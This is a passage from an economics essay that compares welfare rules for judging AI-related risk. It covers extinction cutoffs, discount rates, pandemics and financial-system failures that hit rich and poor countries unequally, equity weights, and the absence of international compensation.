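A stronger aversion to inequality makes the result absurd. At an inequality aversion of 1, g is the logarithm, which falls without limit as well-being approaches zero, so a single certain death would reduce the equivalent for the whole world to zero, as if everyone had died. Adler and Treich recommend setting the zero of the scale low enough that nobody falls below it.

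Another remedy is to count each person's whole life. Suppose that everyone is 40 and would otherwise live to 70, and that well-being is the number of years lived. With an inequality aversion of 1, the shared risk is as good as everyone living to 67, and the scattered deaths are as good as everyone living to 66.2. The gap almost disappears because people who die at 40 have still lived 40 years. Most of this planner's apparent preference for extinction therefore comes from treating people who die early as if they had never lived.

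### Fair risks and catastrophes

Someone who sees extinction as worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths is averse to catastrophes. Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this attitude conflicts with a preference for sharing risks fairly, if the planner looks only at how many people die.

A case with two people illustrates the conflict. Suppose one faces a 20% risk of death and the other faces none. Sharing the danger fairly would give each an independent risk of 10%. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way.

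| | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person bears all the risk | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Each bears half | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Under fair sharing, the chance that both die rises from zero to 1%. A planner who prefers it therefore accepts a small chance of the worst result in exchange for a slightly better chance that nobody dies. Keeney showed that any utility function over the number of deaths that favours fair risks must be "risk prone" in this way. Aversion to catastrophes requires a function that is risk averse over the number of deaths.

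One solution is to value fairness separately instead of deriving it from the number of deaths. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* does this with a utility function that covers the number of deaths, how fairly they are spread and how fair the process was. A planner using it could want everyone to face the same risk and still give extinction an extra penalty.

Adler and Treich describe a more general option, in which the ex post prioritarian applies a second curve, H, to the total for each outcome before averaging. If H flattens as the total rises, the planner is averse to catastrophes. If it steepens, the planner favours shared risks, as with the expected equivalent. In the earlier example, if H is another square root, applied to the average, the value of the shared risk falls to 3.94, while the scattered deaths stay at 4.86. This reproduces the common intuition but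 has a serious drawback. Each person regards a 10% risk of death as equivalent to losing 10% of their well-being, whereas the planner treats the shared risk as a loss of more than a third.

The commenter thinks extinction is worse because it also prevents later generations from living, a reason that doesn't require a second curve. Suppose nine more generations of the same size and well-being would follow the present one, and that the survivors of scattered deaths would quickly restore the population. The scattered deaths would then remove a tenth of one generation, while the shared risk would remove an expected tenth of all ten. The shared risk is ten times as bad simply because the expected loss of lives is ten times as large.

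Bostrom leaves future generations out of the model, so only effects on people alive now count for or against the 97% gamble. In the next table, well-being is remaining years of life, everyone has 40 years left without AI, and the square root is used again.

| Rule | No launch | 97% risk of killing everyone | 97% of people die for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian or ex ante prioritarian | 40 years | 42 years | 42 years |
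| Ex post prioritarian | 40 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Expected equivalent | 40 years | 42 years | 1.3 years |

A planner who uses the expected equivalent can agree that killing 97% of people would be horrible and still accept a 97% risk of extinction, so the commenter's comparison doesn't refute every planner who would take that risk. It is a better objection to ignoring future generations, because counting them makes extinction worse than a massacre with survivors.

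### Doubling everyone's consumption

The same rules can set a risk cutoff for AI. Suppose AI doubles everyone's consumption in the two-country world but carries a one-off risk, δ, of killing everyone. On the logarithmic curve, the rich person's well-being rises from 6 to 6.69 and each poor person's from 3.70 to 4.39.

| Rule | Go ahead if | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (1 − δ) × 24.26 ≥ 20.79 | 14.3% |
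| Ex ante prioritarian | √(1 − δ) × 10.969 ≥ 10.141 | 14.5% |
| Expected equivalent | (1 − δ) × 4.81 ≥ 4.11 | 14.5% |
| Ex post prioritarian | (1 − δ) × 10.969 ≥ 10.141 | 7.5% |

The first test compares total well-being, and the two prioritarian tests compare sums of the square roots of well-being. The ex ante test and the expected equivalent give the same cutoff here because everyone bears the same risk and the square root of a product is the product of the square roots. They also agree for any other power of well-being.

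Both cutoffs are slightly above the utilitarian one because doubling consumption does more for the poor. Deciding only for themselves, each poor person would accept a 15.8% risk and the rich person 10.4%. Giving priority to the poor moves the planner's cutoff towards 15.8%, but never above it. Priority makes little difference to this decision because everyone gains and shares the danger.

The ex post cutoff is about half as high because an ex post prioritarian counts the square root of each person's well-being. A poor person's well-being rises by 19%, but its square root rises by only 9%, and death reduces both to zero.

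This result also depends on where the scale's zero is set. Moving the zero from death to one unit below death raises the ex post cutoff to 10.6% but hardly changes the other cutoffs.

Who receives the gains still matters more than the choice of rule. The next table compares the doubling with the project from the earlier example, which raises world consumption by $40,000 a year.

| Gain | Utilitarian | Ex ante or expected equivalent | Ex post |
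|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption doubles everywhere | 14.3% | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| The rich country gets $40,000 | 3.2% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| The poor country gets $40,000 | 19.4% | 20.2% | 10.6% |

In each row, switching from the utilitarian rule to the ex post rule lowers the cutoff by about half or slightly more. Giving the $40,000 to the rich country instead of the poor one divides the cutoff by at least six under every rule.

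### Money that arrives in bad outcomes

A cutoff applies to a single yes-or-no decision. Governments must also decide how much to spend now on policies that may help only if things go badly later. Fleurbaey and Zuber argue that the standard way of valuing such policies is wrong.

Part of their complaint is that economists use η for attitudes to risk, to time and to inequality all at once. Fleurbaey and Zuber instead let η describe how people feel about risks to their own consumption, and add a separate parameter, ε, for society's aversion to unequal well-being. For values of η below 1, the weight on a person's dollar becomes

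w = (reference income / own income)^(η + ε(1 − η))

If η is 0.5 and ε is 1, the exponent is 1, so someone with a tenth of the reference income has a weight of 10. A utilitarian sets ε to zero, which gives no extra priority to the worse off.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate*, apply this concern for the worst off to the discount rate. They calculate that a dollar spent now must return $4.02 in a century to be worthwhile at a rate of 1.4%, and $14.36 at 2.7%. At a negative rate, a return of less than a dollar is enough.

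They give two reasons for a low or negative discount rate on climate policies. Future growth is uncertain, and these policies do the most good in the outcomes where the climate does the most damage. The policies may also help the poorest people, if they are the most vulnerable to climate change. To illustrate the first reason, suppose that in a hundred years people will be equally likely to consume four times as much as today or a quarter as much, and that η is 1. Each project below pays $1 on average.

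| When the money arrives | Value in today's dollars | Implied discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only if people are richer ($2) | $0.25 | 1.4% |
| In either case ($1) | $2.13 | −0.75% |
| Only if people are poorer ($2) | $4.00 | −1.4% |

*Climate policies deserve a negative discount rate* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2012), an earlier draft, concluded that the discount rate for the very long run should focus on the most disadvantaged people in the worst case. *Discounting, risk and inequality* (Zuber and Fleurbaey, 2015) also rejects the common practice of using one discount rate for every public project. The right rate depends on the project's risks and on who gains and loses from it.

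For AI, this is a good argument for funds that would support poor people if automation destroyed their livelihoods. It doesn't apply directly to preventing extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to receive the money, and if prevention succeeds, the people it saves may be rich. The value of prevention comes from their whole lives, not from a few extra dollars when money is scarce.

### The dismal theorem

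In an extreme case, bad outcomes can make the expected value of a future dollar infinite. Suppose future consumption falls to half of today's level with a probability of 1/2, to a quarter with a probability of 1/4, to an eighth with a probability of 1/8, and so on. With η at 1, an extra dollar in those cases is worth 2, 4 or 8 times as much as it is today. Each case therefore adds 1 to the dollar's expected value, and the sum grows without limit.

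If the probability of disasters falls slowly enough as they get worse, a utilitarian should give absolute priority to future consumption, however small the chance of the worst cases. The economist Martin Weitzman called this kind of result the "dismal theorem". Fleurbaey and Zuber say the weak point is the assumption that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable at the lowest possible level of consumption. If its value there is only very high, the discount rate stays finite. They also say that the most extreme temperatures would be more accurately described as extinction than as bare survival. Citing the economist Thomas Schelling, they add that if future people get priority because they might be poor, people who are certainly poor today have a stronger claim.

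Their own rule brings the dismal result back if the overall level of well-being is similar in all outcomes and society gives absolute priority to anyone at the very bottom. It can reverse the result if everyone becomes poor together, because a person's weight depends on how other people are doing. Suppose g is the square root and someone has a well-being of 1. If everyone else also has 1, an extra unit for that person has a weight of 1. If half the population has 9 and the rest have 1, the equally distributed equivalent is 4 and the weight is 2.

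Fleurbaey and Zuber consider a case where all generations share the same uncertain growth rate, which could be extremely negative. If the planning horizon is long enough, the discount rate approaches the highest possible growth rate. The planner then focuses mainly on the good outcomes rather than the catastrophes. They concede that this may seem disturbing, but reply that most policies help many people at once. A flood defence that protects a large number of poor people in a bad outcome can still be worth more than a new railway in a good one.

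That reply is reasonable for floods, but it also means the expected equivalent is a poor choice for anyone who wants to give special weight to worldwide disasters. The curve in the rule penalizes inequality within an outcome, and a disaster that ruins everyone equally creates no such inequality.

### Changing plans and overruling people

Ex ante prioritarians face a different problem, because their plans can change as soon as the uncertainty ends. *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism* (Adler and Treich, 2016) illustrates this with a story from the economist Roger Myerson. A father can pay for eight years of college, and he wants his two children to end up equal. If each child gets four years, both will become teachers. If one gets all eight, that child will become a doctor and the other a clerk. Both children prefer an even chance of becoming the doctor or the clerk to becoming a teacher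 for certain.

Before the coin toss, a father who is an ex ante prioritarian supports the gamble because it improves both children's prospects equally. After the toss, he sees one child far ahead of the other and wants to make them both teachers. Governments could similarly agree to an AI race that each has an equal chance of winning, then refuse to let the winner keep the gains.

A related weakness is that an ex ante prioritarian chooses policy B in the earlier example, even though policy A gives a better distribution in either outcome. Adler and Treich consider such cases a strong argument for judging policies by their results.

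The choice of rule also affects how much to save for an uncertain future, which Adler and Treich study as the problem of dividing a cake before anyone knows its size. Suppose two generations share a stock of either 60 or 140 units, with equal chances, and the first must take its share before finding out. If well-being is the square root of consumption and g is again the square root, the first generation takes these amounts:

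| Rule | Share of the first generation |
|---|---|
| Ex ante prioritarian | 41.0 |
| Utilitarian | 39.3 |
| Expected equivalent | 39.3 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 38.2 |

A utilitarian saves a little extra in case the stock is small, which makes the second generation better off on average. An ex ante prioritarian gives more to the first generation to narrow that gap. An ex post prioritarian gives more weight to the case where the second generation has very little, and so saves more than the utilitarian. Giving priority to the worse off can therefore mean more or less precaution, depending on whether the planner considers people's expected or actual well-being.

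The main objection to ex post prioritarianism is that it can override what everybody wants. If AI doubles everyone's consumption at a 10% risk, all five people would choose to go ahead, but an ex post prioritarian would refuse because their cutoff is a 7.5% risk.

Overruling a unanimous choice to gamble can make sense if the gamble is certain to create losers. Overruling it is much harder to justify when everyone shares a risk of extinction, because nobody gains at anyone else's expense. A planner might still refuse the gamble on behalf of future generations, or because people underestimate the danger, but neither reason involves priority for the worse off. For a risk that everyone shares, the expected equivalent seems the best of these ways to give priority to the poor, provided the planner accounts separately for the people extinction would prevent from existing.

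### People who would never be born

None of the rules settles how to count people who may never exist. This is a particular difficulty for ex ante prioritarians, who need an expected well-being for each person. Adler and Treich note that it isn't obvious how to calculate one for such a person.

Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, make the choices explicit in a model of climate policy with a risk of extinction. For a history in which N people ever live, they measure welfare as

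welfare = N^(β−1) × Σ [u(c) − u(c̄)]

The parameter β determines how much population size matters. At β = 1 the planner adds up everyone's well-being, and at β = 0 the planner averages it. The parameter c̄ is a consumption threshold. When β = 1, adding a person who consumes exactly c̄ makes the world neither better nor worse.

Suppose again that nine more generations would follow the present one, each the same size and equally well off, at a level above the threshold. A history with all ten is worth 10 times as much as a history with only the first if β is 1, about 3 times as much if β is 0.5, and no more if β is 0. On the average view (β = 0), ending humanity after one generation would therefore be no loss, as long as that generation lived out its life.

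A threshold above the level of a life barely worth living also disadvantages poor countries. Philosophers propose such a threshold to avoid what Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion", that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Suppose the planner sets the threshold at a well-being of 4, which corresponds to about $5,400 a year in the two-country world. Each future person on $4,000 then counts as making the world slightly worse, even though their life is well worth living. Raising the threshold to this level reduces the next generation's total value from 20.8 to 0.8.

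Such a planner has less reason to fear extinction. If AI doubles consumption for the present generation and one more, and the threshold applies only to the unborn, the utilitarian cutoff rises from 14.3% to 24.3%. A threshold that looks modest in a rich country can therefore give the survival of poor countries almost no value.

Fleurbaey and Zuber prefer a version of their rule in which larger populations add value at a diminishing rate. If that value also has an upper limit, and a life barely worth living is the neutral point for a society of equals, the rule avoids the repugnant conclusion. It also avoids ranking a population of terrible lives above a much larger one whose lives are all worth living. But this upper limit also limits how bad extinction can be.

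As with Jones's lower discount rate, counting future people doesn't always favour caution about AI. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births each year stays the same and AI doubles the length of every life. A utilitarian who gives all generations equal weight would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for those longer lives.

In *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020) found that a preference for large populations and a low aversion to inequality favour the most ambitious climate policy, although the effect of inequality aversion sometimes reverses. Higher inequality aversion reduces the welfare lost by giving up consumption now, but also reduces the gain from preventing extinction. Jones's calculations leave out the second effect because they hold the average American's value of a year of life fixed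 as γ changes.

*Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2023) found that people with very low and very high aversion to inequality can support similar climate policies. Greater aversion gives less weight to ordinary damage to future people, but more weight to a catastrophe. A stronger preference for large populations also favors lower emissions, except at extreme levels of inequality aversion, where it makes almost no difference.

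## Disasters that leave survivors and strike countries unequally

Extinction kills everyone in every country, but a lesser disaster leaves survivors, some of whom lose far more than others. It can also change who is poor, so weights calculated beforehand may no longer fit. The acceptable risk then depends on who bears the losses as well as who receives AI's gains.

AI could contribute to a severe pandemic or a long failure of digital and financial systems. Governments have recent reason to take such disasters seriously. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network.

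### A loss of 20% of world consumption

Suppose a disaster permanently destroys 20% of consumption in the two-country world but kills nobody. The five people consume $56,000 a year between them, so they lose $11,200 a year. Utility is 6 + ln c, as before. The last column converts the welfare loss into dollars at the rich person's income, where one unit of utility is worth $40,000.

| Who bears the loss | Rich person is left with | Each poor person is left with | Welfare loss | In the rich person's dollars |
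|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rich country | $28,800 | $4,000 | 0.33 | $13,100 |
| Everyone, in proportion to consumption | $32,000 | $3,200 | 1.12 | $44,600 |
| Everyone, in equal amounts | $37,760 | $1,760 | 3.34 | $133,700 |
| The poor country | $40,000 | $1,200 | 4.82 | $192,600 |

Losing the same $11,200 does about fifteen times as much harm if the poor country bears the loss instead of the rich one. Each poor person would have about $3.30 a day left, just above the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3. The five people's total utility before the disaster is 20.79, so a planner who adds up utilities would consider the poor country's loss as bad as a 23% risk of extinction. If the rich country bore the loss, the equivalent risk would be 1.6%.

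The fifteen-fold range comes from logarithmic utility (η = 1), and other values of η change it greatly. The next table gives an extra dollar at an income of $40,000 the same value for every η, so that the rows are comparable.

| η | Rich country bears the loss | Proportional loss | Poor country bears the loss | Poor country's figure divided by rich country's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.14 | 3.8 |
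| 1 | 0.33 | 1.12 | 4.82 | 15 |
| 1.4 | 0.35 | 2.58 | 15.5 | 44 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 10.3 | 93 | 240 |

The rich country's column hardly moves, so an analyst who studied only disasters in rich countries could easily conclude that η doesn't matter much.

### Why fixed weights fail for large losses

At η = 1, the poor country's weight is 10. Applying that weight to the whole $11,200 loss gives a welfare loss of 2.8, well below the true 4.82. A weight of 10 is right for the first dollar lost by a person on $4,000. Each further dollar lost reduces welfare by more than the one before, so the weight reaches 33 by the time consumption has fallen to $1,200. The average weight over the whole fall is 17.2.

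The size of the error depends on f, the fraction of consumption a person loses. The true loss divided by the fixed-weight estimate is −ln(1 − f) / f at η = 1, and 1 / (1 − f) at η = 2.

| Share of consumption lost | True loss as a multiple of the estimate, η = 1 | The same, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 1.72 | 3.33 |
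| 90% | 2.56 | 10.0 |

Fixed weights are therefore good enough for an ordinary recession but badly wrong for a collapse. Zito Guerriero and colleagues warn of the same error with the social cost of carbon, which measures the harm from one more ton. Multiplying it by a very large number of tons understates the total harm.

Fixed weights overstate how much AI's successes help poor people, which is why they made the acceptable risk too high in the earlier AI project. They also understate the harm to poor people from AI disasters, so using them throughout an analysis makes AI look better than it is.

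Fixed weights also understate losses to people who become poor. If a financial collapse took 90% of the rich person's consumption, they would live on $4,000 too, and an extra dollar would be worth ten times as much to them as before. An analyst who kept their weight at 1 would record a loss of 0.9 instead of 2.3. Comparing total utility with and without the disaster corrects this error, as it does for large gains.

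### Climate damage placed on the poorest

Dennig and colleagues studied how much the distribution of climate damage within regions matters. They modified RICE, a climate model in which everyone within a region has the same consumption, by splitting each of its 12 regions into five income groups. They then varied ξ (xi), the income elasticity of damage. Everyone loses the same percentage of income at ξ = 1 and the same number of dollars at ξ = 0. At ξ = −1, the dollar loss is inversely proportional to income.

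They imagine two equally large groups, with incomes of $4,000 and $40,000 per person, that together lose 5% of their combined income, or $2,200 for every two people, one from each group. The last two columns below show the welfare loss, with the proportional case set to 1.

| ξ | Poorer person loses | Richer person loses | Welfare loss, η = 1 | Welfare loss, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 (5%) | $2,000 (5%) | 1 | 1 |
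| 0 | $1,100 (27.5%) | $1,100 (2.75%) | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| −1 | $2,000 (50%) | $200 (0.5%) | 6.8 | 17.3 |

Dennig and colleagues used an η of 2, following Nordhaus. When damage was proportional to income, the best carbon price was very close to the one from a model with no inequality within regions. It was much higher when everyone in a region lost the same dollar amount. When damage was inversely proportional to income (ξ = −1), the price rose to roughly what the simpler model would give under the Stern Review's assumptions about discounting and inequality aversion. So the distribution of damage mattered about as much as the choice between Nordhaus's and Stern's assumptions, and income inequality within regions had little effect unless the poor lost a larger share of their income than the rich.

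The averages concealed very bad outcomes. When damage was inversely proportional to income, the poorest fifth of Africans saw no growth even under the climate policy that was optimal in the simpler model. Marc Fleurbaey, a co-author, said in Princeton SPIA's *More Aggressive Climate Policies Are Needed to Save the Future Poor* (2015) that even modest warming will bring catastrophes to the most vulnerable people. An AI disaster that looks like a bad recession in world statistics could likewise be a catastrophe for a billion people.

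Governments could redistribute income instead, an option Dennig and colleagues tested with ξ at 0. They found that every region would have to tax consumption at 65% and return the revenue to its people in equal amounts to bring the carbon price down to its level in the model without inequality. They generously assumed that such a tax would not harm the economy.

The evidence on ξ is the weak point. Dennig and colleagues think it is probably below 1, but they found few numerical estimates. One study of tropical storms put it at 0.4. No comparable estimate exists for disasters involving AI, so the best guide is how similar past shocks have affected rich and poor.

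### A severe pandemic

COVID-19 is a precedent. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. Middle-income countries suffered 81% of them, high-income countries 15% and low-income countries 4%. The low-income figure is small partly because the virus mostly killed old people, and the poorest countries have few of them. The figure is also uncertain because many of those countries don't record deaths reliably. A pandemic that killed young adults would hit poor countries much harder.

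In national accounts, COVID-19 was close to a proportional loss. Advanced economies ended 2020 roughly six percentage points below the IMF's forecasts from that January, and so did emerging and developing ones. Output fell by about 4% in the first group and about 2% in the second, but the second had been growing faster.

According to the World Bank, the COVID-19 pandemic cut the incomes of the poorest 40% of the world's people by about 4% on average, twice the percentage lost by the richest 20%. About 70 million more people fell into extreme poverty in 2020. For someone on $4,000 a year, a 4% loss is $160, and for someone on $40,000, a 2% loss is $800. The richer person loses five times as many dollars, but if utility is logarithmic in income, the poorer person suffers about twice the harm.

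COVID-19 vaccines reached rich countries first. At the end of 2021, about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while most people in high-income countries had. If a pandemic cuts everyone's consumption by 20% until a vaccine arrives, and the poor country waits two years while the rich country waits one, the poor country's extra year raises the world's welfare loss by 80%.

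The standard economic treatment of such events leaves out these differences. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) models two kinds of catastrophe, one that reduces everyone's consumption and one that kills a random share of the population but leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. Its example of the second is the 1918–19 influenza pandemic, which killed 4% to 5% of people in Europe and the United States with little effect on output. COVID-19 killed a far smaller share but badly damaged the economy, so a severe pandemic now could plausibly both kill many people and reduce the survivors' consumption.

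Martin and Pindyck measure each threat by the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to eliminate it. They value a life at seven times lifetime consumption, so with η at 2, killing 5% of people is as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 26%. With η at 3, society should be willing to pay about 10% of consumption every year to eliminate an influenza-like pandemic that comes on average once in 50 years and kills about 4% of people. Avoiding sharp economic contractions is worth about 23%. On more pessimistic assumptions, the figures are 18% and 31%.

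The two threats also make each other worse. About 40% of the amount that people would pay to avoid pandemics comes from the risk of an economic contraction, because a contraction leaves less consumption and makes each remaining dollar more valuable. So the separate figures don't add up to the value of removing both threats. *Death and Destruction* (Martin and Pindyck 2017) describes a society facing five catastrophes, each worth averting on its own, where the best choice may be to avert only three. Assessing one project at a time fails for large changes for much the same reason that fixed weights do. A government that assesses AI safeguards one by one could therefore choose the wrong set.

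The method is hard to apply across countries with unequal incomes. Martin and Pindyck give everyone the same consumption and acknowledge that their treatment of death would cause problems in comparisons between countries. If everyone values life at seven times their own consumption and η is above 1, their formula implies that a poorer person loses more utility by dying, although they say the opposite. The death of someone with a tenth of the reference income counts ten times as much as a death at that income when η is 2, and a hundred times as much when η is 3. They also note that in published estimates the value of life rises only about half as fast as income, which is hard to reconcile with an η above 1.

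On the logarithmic curve, where people die matters much less than where they lose income. Suppose a pandemic kills 5% of the people in the two-country world, where the two populations are again in the millions and in the same proportion.

| Where all the deaths occur | Welfare loss | Loss in unweighted dollars |
|---|---|---|
| The rich country | 1.50 | $60,000 |
| The poor country | 0.92 | $3,700 |

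The welfare loss from a death differs by a factor of 1.6 between the countries, and an analyst who values every life equally would find no difference. In unweighted dollars, the loss differs by a factor of 16. A given loss of income has the same unweighted dollar value whoever bears it, but the welfare loss differs by a factor of 15. Unweighted analysis of a pandemic is therefore very sensitive to where deaths occur, even though location should matter less for deaths than for lost income.

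If a pandemic kills 5% of people in both countries and cuts the survivors' combined consumption by 20%, deaths make up half of the total harm when all survivors lose the same percentage, but less than a fifth when the poor country bears the whole economic loss. The death toll is usually the headline figure for a pandemic, but it could be a poor guide to the harm if poor countries also suffered an economic collapse.

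### A long failure of digital and financial systems

A failure of payment networks, banks and cloud computing would begin mostly in rich countries. The danger is that many systems fail together. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international watchdog, has told financial and technology companies to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several firms or in technology they share.

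The direct effect on the poorest countries would be smaller, because they have few data centres and many of their people are offline. A farmer who sells maize for cash loses little on the day a cloud provider goes down. But dependence on digital services doesn't always rise with income. Most adults in Kenya use mobile money, and a family there may have no bank branch or credit card to use if the service fails.

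The indirect effects would spread much further. Importers in rich countries would cancel orders if they couldn't pay for them. Migrants might lose their jobs, or keep them and have no way to send money home. The damage from the 2026 war in the Middle East spread similarly, through energy prices, to poor countries that import energy and are far from the fighting.

Food prices are probably the most dangerous channel, because poor people spend so much of their income on food. Suppose the failure disrupts shipping and trade credit, food prices rise by 30%, and each poor person spends half their income on food while the rich person spends a tenth. To keep eating the same food, a poor person would have to spend another $600 a year, or 15% of their consumption. The rich person would have to spend another $1,200, or 3%. The four poor people would bear two-thirds of the total cost, though they account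 for 29% of consumption. In Dennig and colleagues' terms, ξ would be about 0.3. Farmers who sell more food than they buy would gain, so the effect on a real country would depend on how many of its poor people grow food for sale.

A small spillover is enough to change the assessment. If the rich country bears the entire $11,200 loss from the earlier example, the welfare loss is 0.33. The welfare loss doubles if 13% of the financial loss passes to the poor country, where each person then loses $360 a year. A disaster can therefore do most of its financial damage in rich countries but cause at least half of its welfare loss in poor ones.

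### When the disaster outweighs the gains

Suppose AI will either raise world consumption by $11,200 a year or reduce it by the same amount, with no risk of extinction. In unweighted dollars, going ahead is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below 50%, regardless of who gains or loses. A planner who adds up utilities would accept a chance of disaster up to G / (G + L), where G is the welfare gain and L is the welfare loss.

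| Who gains if AI succeeds | Rich country bears the disaster | Proportional disaster | Poor country bears the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich country | 43% | 18% | 5% |
| Everyone, in proportion to consumption | 74% | 45% | 16% |
| The poor country | 87% | 66% | 31% |

By the earlier rule for small gains and losses, weighting lowers the acceptable risk when the poor country's share of the losses is larger than its share of the gains. When gains and losses are large, weighting can lower the acceptable risk even if the two shares are equal. In the bottom right-hand cell, the poor country receives all the gains and bears all the losses, and the acceptable risk falls from 50% to 31%. The average weight is 7.6 on its gains and 17.2 on its losses, because an extra dollar matters less as people get richer.

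| Poor country's share of the gains | Share of the losses above which weighting lowers the acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| None | any share, including zero |
| 18% | 14% |
| 29% (proportional) | 22% |
| 100% | 56% |

The 18% is the share of AI's gains that poorer countries receive in the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s. With that share, if the result from the two-country world holds more generally, weighting would lower the acceptable risk of an unequal disaster when poorer countries bore more than about a seventh of the money losses. A pandemic with economic effects like those of COVID-19 would easily exceed that threshold, since poorer countries lost roughly in proportion to their output. A digital failure might not exceed it if the damage stayed in rich countries, and weighting would then raise the acceptable risk. A digital failure that greatly increased food prices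 would exceed it.

These thresholds don't depend on how long the disaster lasts. A loss that lasts one year in thirty counts for a thirtieth as much as one that lasts all thirty, both in utility and in unweighted dollars. Under both methods, a higher chance of disaster is acceptable when the disaster is shorter, so the percentages in the first table apply only if the losses last as long as the gains. Martin and Pindyck treat economic contractions as permanent, although they cite evidence that countries on average regain about half of the lost output.

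The possibility of a lesser disaster also lowers the extinction risk that a planner can accept. The final table shows this for the earlier AI project that raises world consumption by $40,000 a year, now with a 10% chance that AI instead causes a permanent loss of 20% of today's consumption.

| Who receives the $40,000 | Extinction cutoff with no lesser disaster | Rich country bears the disaster | Proportional disaster | Poor country bears the disaster |
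|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rich country | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Everyone, in proportion to consumption | 11.5% | 10.2% | 9.9% | 8.3% |
| The poor country | 19.4% | 17.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |

The unweighted cutoff falls from 11.8% to 10.3% in every case. The planner's cutoff falls most sharply, from 3.2% to 0.7%, when the rich country gets the gains and the poor country bears the disaster. If the chance of that disaster rises above about 12.6%, the planner rejects the project even if there is no risk of extinction.

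## Weighing harm abroad when no transfers follow

Many economists accept that a dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one, yet leave equity weights out of cost-benefit analysis. They would choose the policy with the largest total gain and then use taxes and transfers to help anyone who loses from it. Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, pairs each policy with a tax adjustment that cancels its effect on distribution, so that the policy can be judged on efficiency alone.

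*On the Use of Distributional Weights in Social Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1980) summarizes two objections to weights raised by the economist Arnold Harberger. If weights differ too much between people, they can justify very wasteful projects. They can also imply tax rates that fall as income rises, which the public considers unfair. In the two-country world, a poor person's dollar has a weight of 10, so a planner would approve a project that took $9 from the rich person to bring the poor person $1. Giving the poor person the $9 directly would be far better, if anyone were willing to do it.

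The standard argument works when transfers are free and certain. Suppose a world government divided all income equally, with or without AI. Everyone in the two-country world would then consume $11,200 a year without the $40,000 AI project and $19,200 with it. The risk cutoff is

δ* = 1 − (6 + ln 0.28) / (6 + ln 0.48) = 10.2%

If the government shares out the gain, it doesn't matter which country receives it first. Without transfers, the cutoff was 3.2% if the rich country received the gain and 19.4% if the poor country did.

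### Compensation that nobody pays

Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, accept that the tax-and-transfer argument may sometimes hold within a country, but point out that no tax authority operates above the national level. People in Niger receive no compensation for deaths that American emissions will cause there decades from now.

Foreign aid is the nearest substitute for transfers, but donor governments cut it by more than 23% in 2025, the steepest annual fall on record (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026, *Aid is shrinking*). UZA (2026, *Rivojlanayotgan mamlakatlarga xalqaro yordam rekord darajada kamaydi*) put the 2025 total at $174 billion and attributed the fall mainly to a 56.9% cut by the United States. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development expects aid to fall by a further 6.9% in 2026, and aid to sub-Saharan Africa by 11.6%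 (RTP, 2026, *Ajuda ao Desenvolvimento deve cair este ano 6,9%*).

High-income countries produce about $62 trillion a year, by Fan and Nguyen's figures, so aid is roughly 0.3% of their output. Aid is also about 6% of the world's military spending, which reached $2.9 trillion according to EconoTimes' *SIPRI Estimates a $179 Billion Gap Between Aid Needs and Commitments* (2026).

Without transfers, the defence of unweighted dollars rests on the compensation test, which a policy passes if the winners could pay the losers, even if they never do. The economist Amartya Sen objected that this test is either redundant or unacceptable, as Zito Guerriero and colleagues explain. It is redundant if the winners do pay, because everyone is then better off and no test is needed. If they don't pay, it is unacceptable because it uses some people's gains to justify other people's losses.

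AI is a poor case for some economists' reply that winners and losers change places over many policies, so nobody loses systematically. Extinction leaves no later policy to offset the losses, and the same few countries may keep receiving the gains. Bressler and Heal cite a stricter version of the test, from the economist Kenneth Arrow and colleagues, based on whether compensation is likely to happen.

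For large risks, adding up dollars doesn't even show whether compensation is possible. The unweighted test approves the $40,000 project at any risk up to 11.8%. At a 10% risk, the rich person would need about $77,900 a year to be as well off as before, and each poor person about $6,030. Together, the five people would need about $102,000, but the world would produce only $96,000. The highest risk at which the winners could compensate the losers is 9.1%. The unweighted test sets the limit too high because it relies on what people would pay to avoid small risks.

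### Weights that freeze the world's incomes

Many climate models do add up utilities, but use weights that cancel the advantage of giving money to the poor. These Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, are inversely proportional to the marginal utility of consumption:

Negishi weight = 1 / u′(c) = c^η

Negishi weights multiply a person's utility, whereas equity weights multiply a person's dollars. At η = 1, the rich person in the two-country world has a Negishi weight of 1 and each poor person has a weight of 0.1. At η = 2, each poor person's weight falls to 0.01.

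| | Rich person | Each poor person |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from an extra $40 a year | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Negishi weight | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted utility | 0.001 | 0.001 |

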